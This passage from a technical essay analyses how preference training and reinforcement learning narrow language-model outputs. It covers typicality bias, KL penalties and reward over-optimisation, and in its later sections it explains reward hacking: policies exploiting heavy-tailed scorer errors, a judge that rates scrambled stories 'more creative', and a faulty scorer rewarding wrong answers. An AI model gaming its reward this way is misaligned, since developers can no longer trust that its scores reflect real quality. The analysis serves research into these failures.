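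With an informative reward, the signal accumulates faster than the noise. Suppose the checker gives 1 to the true capitals and 0 to Sydney, and training uses one draw per update with no baseline. At a learning rate of 1, the first update changes the parameter for Paris by +0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If this mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the signal would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number, so the signal would overtake the noise after about 19 updates.

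But this signal mostly separates right answers from wrong ones. Once the model no longer outputs Sydney, every answer scores 1, so a perfectly accurate 0/1 reward becomes constant. Under the plain update without a baseline, the model then keeps drifting among Paris, Rome and Oslo until one dominates. GRPO stops changing the model once every answer scores 1, so any narrowing it causes among the right answers has to happen earlier, while some groups still contain mistakes.

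## A preference reward that favours familiar text

Unlike a coin toss, a reward learned from human choices carries a lot of information, but some of it may be about the wrong thing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare outputs favour familiar text, and that training on their choices makes models less varied. In one of their examples, a chat model asked for a joke about cars told the same one five times out of five. In another, three stories in a row had a woman called Elara vanish and leave her side of the bed cold. (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as a habit of Google's Gemma models.)

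Developers usually collect preferences by showing a rater two responses and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model r using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of x beating y are exp(r(x) − r(y)). If raters choose x three times as often as y, x's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than y's.

Zhang and colleagues split this reward into two parts:

r(x) = q(x) + α log base(x)

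Here q is the true quality of the output, and α measures the strength of typicality bias, which is raters' preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability.

### How large the bias is

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, raters on average found the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more probable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

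A broader check used four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 54% to 62% of pairs.

The bias is consistent but moderate, and some of it may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more probable than clumsy writing, in which case a preference for the better answer also counts towards α. The broader check is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't hold correctness constant and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets.

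### How the bias sharpens a model

With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution. Substituting the biased reward makes it proportional to

base(x) exp([q(x) + α log base(x)]/β) = base(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(x)/β)

If the right answers tie on true quality, the last factor is the same for all of them. The bias then raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. In the capitals example with α = β, the ratio 5 : 2 : 1 becomes 25 : 4 : 1. These are the shares among the right answers:

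| α/β | Exponent | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.933 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The last row uses α = 0.57 and β = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, any positive α makes Paris the single best output, because it breaks the tie.

A developer can remedy this sharpening by removing the bias from the reward, whereas the two thought experiments had no bias to remove because their scores were already correct. Without the bias, α is zero and the optimum keeps the ratio 5 : 2 : 1 at every β. MARA, the reward rewriting by GX-Chen and colleagues, goes further by adding a bonus for improbable answers. This amounts to setting α = −β, which makes the exponent zero and the right answers equally likely.

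The table probably overstates the effect on longer texts, because the derivation uses the probability of the whole text, while the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token. These are equivalent for one-token answers, but the whole-text version gives absurd results for longer ones. If each token has a log-probability of about −2, ten extra tokens would lower the reward by 0.57 × 20 = 11.4, and raters would choose the shorter of two equally good responses about 90,000 times as often as the longer one.

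With the per-token average, the exponent for texts of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). For 100 tokens and β = 0.1, that is 1.057 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent this close to 1 can matter, because texts differ so much in probability. Raters favour a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival by odds of 1.42 to 1. At β = 0.1 the tilt raises these odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the response's probability relative to its rival by about 33. The whole-text formula would multiply it by about 10^152.

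The tenth power comes from β, so it also applies to differences that aren't biases. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers two completions, one preferred by 80% of raters and the other by 20%. If the base model finds them equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favours the first by 4^10 to one, about a million to one. The reward here accurately reflects the raters' split, so correcting it wouldn't help.

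Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias can cause collapse "even with a perfect reward model". By "perfect" they mean a reward model that reproduces the raters' choices. Such a model is perfect in the sense of the second thought experiment only if the designers want to satisfy the raters' taste for the familiar. If they want quality alone, a reward model that copies the raters exactly is still misspecified.

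### How much of the loss comes from preferences

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of the open Tulu-3 70B model's poems over the course of its training, using the average difference in meaning between poems written for the same prompt. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity, but 71% of the total loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preference comparisons.

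Other evidence on which training stage reduces diversity most is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues also found large losses of diversity in supervised fine-tuning, whereas *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and dataset, and that some models produce outputs that are too varied. The stage that reduces diversity most probably depends on the training data.

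Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested predictability more directly, using short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models. To the base model of the other family, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and 24.0% less after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. If typicality bias dominated the preference stage, DPO should have made the stories more predictable, but by this measure it made them slightly less so. (Each family's own finished model did find the DPO stories more familiar, which may reflect a house style that outsiders don't share.)

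They also tested whether training makes models prefer more predictable text when they act as judges, since developers often use models in place of human raters. Judges were asked which of two stories was better. In the main estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so an increase of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

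Models can also narrow without any preference data. Among the models Karouzos and colleagues studied that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also finds that training on correct answers favours the ones that were already likely. A finished model's preference for typical answers is therefore weak evidence of biased raters.

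The experiment that would settle the question is to train the same model twice, once on ordinary preferences and once on preferences with the bias removed. Zhang and colleagues list debiased reward models as future work and instead propose a prompt. Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes and their probabilities. On poems, it kept the diversity of the Tulu model at around 30% after DPO, against 10.8% for ordinary requests. In a separate study, people rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

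| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found little benefit from also asking for probabilities on questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt simply asked for all answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

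The prompt is useful, and it shows that a model can still know many answers when it gives only one. As in the quiz example, though, even a deterministic model can write a varied list, so the prompt should help whether the narrowing came from raters, example answers or the optimiser, and its success doesn't identify which of them was the cause.

### Exploits that leave room for variety

Unlike most reward errors, typicality bias favours outputs that were already common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward errors in general by replacing human raters with a large reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results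 with the large reward model.

As the proxy score rose, the reference score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and beyond it more optimisation makes the outputs worse. Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better reference scores.

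Neither the scores nor the KL divergence measures variety. In the capitals example, a policy that always answers Paris has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the base model. A policy that splits its answers evenly between Rome and Oslo is more varied, but its divergence is higher, at 1.26.

Their other method, best-of-n sampling, shows that over-optimisation doesn't require collapse onto one text. It draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reference score eventually fell here too. But a response can be kept only if it is among the n draws, so best-of-n can make no text more than n times as probable as before. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000. At that n, a text that the initial model writes once in 10^40 attempts is produced at most once in about 10^35. The selected responses will therefore almost never be identical, though they may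 exploit the same flaw in the proxy score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. The models exploited length, among other features, and a model can lengthen a story on any subject. In experiments by Nik Khah and Bahreini, one Zephyr judge, asked which of two texts was "more creative", chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Nobody trained a model against this judge, but a model that exploited it could scramble the words differently every time.

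*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far from the base model a given set of preference data can safely take a policy. It defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. Typicality bias need not cause over-optimisation by that definition. If Paris, Rome and Oslo are equally good answers, changing their ratio from 5 : 2 : 1 to 25 : 4 : 1 leaves the average true score unchanged, so the reference reward wouldn't fall.

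### Why a KL penalty may not contain the error

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. In their setup, it acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the reference score at a given distance. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail much more badly. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper treats the reward as true utility plus an error and examines how often the base model produces outputs with enormous errors. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

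Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy can leave the base model almost unchanged and make only the outputs above t more common, raising their total probability to 1/t:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, base model | Chance, new policy | Rise in average reward | KL from the base model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
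| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays about the same while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Making the last row's exploit a hundred times as common would raise the average reward by 150, at a KL of only 0.003. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed reward allows this. If true utility is light-tailed, such policies can get arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the base model. With a heavy-tailed reward, the tilted distribution doesn't exist, because the total Z is infinite at every β.

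These policies are also about as varied as the base model, since they behave like it in all but a tiny fraction of answers. Entropy and KL would both look healthy while the average reward climbed.

The penalty works better when the error has light tails. If the error follows a normal distribution with variance 1, raising its average by 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.5²/2, or about 1.1. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility, because outputs with high scores tend to have higher utility as well as higher error.

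Independence between the scorer's errors and utility matters a great deal. In one counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the scorer makes large errors on outputs with utility between −1 and 1 and none on the others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated mediocre outputs, so selecting for score brings average utility back to zero, even though utility and error both have light tails.

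Kwa and colleagues think this kind of link between error and utility explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa's team examined two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for token sequences that one of them would score unusually high. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, too little to justify that much divergence. But the search covered only a small part of the possible texts.

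Their theorem also concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. An output that the base model produces once in 10^18 attempts will never turn up in a normal run. Poor exploration therefore protects the model, and a better search could remove that protection. A bounded reward, such as a 0/1 checker, rules out the catastrophic version, because an exploit that appears in one output in a million can raise the average reward by at most a millionth of the reward's range. It doesn't rule out ordinary reward hacking, in which the exploit becomes common.

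### How hacking and collapse affect each other

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that too little diversity means "repetitive, reward-hacked responses". Low diversity and reward hacking often occur together, but neither implies the other. Suppose a faulty scorer gives 1 to Sydney, Toronto, Lagos and Lima, and 0 to every European capital. A policy that gives these four answers equally often is wrong every time, but its entropy is 1.39, higher than the base model's 1.22. The Paris-only policy has zero entropy and is right every time.

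A model can collapse onto nonsense while ranking outputs correctly. *ECHO* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses for a driving agent. On 600 new lists, the model put the right response first 99.5% of the time, but when it had to write a response, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt". The training objective depended only on the relative probabilities of the listed responses, so it didn't control which other outputs gained the probability those responses lost. Fourteen of 17 model lineages collapsed in similar tests. A wrong ranking can't explain this failure, but it also differs from the distribution collapse in the first thought experiment because the surviving output was useless.

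When a model has both problems, collapse can hide the misspecified reward. Suppose the base model produces Toronto once in a thousand answers, and the scorer mistakenly gives Toronto 2 and the true capitals 1. A group of eight rollouts contains Toronto only 0.8% of the time, so the policy may settle on Paris before it samples Toronto. Once Toronto's probability has fallen to one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 groups is only 8%. The reward then looks accurate because the policy almost never produces the answer that is scored wrongly.

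If a developer then adds exploration to restore variety, the policy may discover the answer "Toronto". Under an entropy bonus with τ = 0.1, the optimal policy would give that answer 99.99% of the time, because the bonus is far too small to offset an extra point of reward. Pan and colleagues describe a related risk with learned rewards. As training takes the policy into regions outside the reward model's training data, the reward model has to extrapolate, so new errors can appear long after the early checks.

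Reward hacking can also end in collapse. The proof that expected reward has a single best output holds for any scores, including wrong ones. Suppose the scorer gives 2.0 to Toronto, 1.9 to Lagos and 1.8 to Sydney. Early in training, the policy may use all three, and its entropy may even rise. But always answering Toronto maximises expected reward, so the finished model shows both hacking and collapse. Correcting only Toronto's score would move the optimum to Lagos. Correcting all three scores would make the model name true capitals again, though perhaps only one of them.
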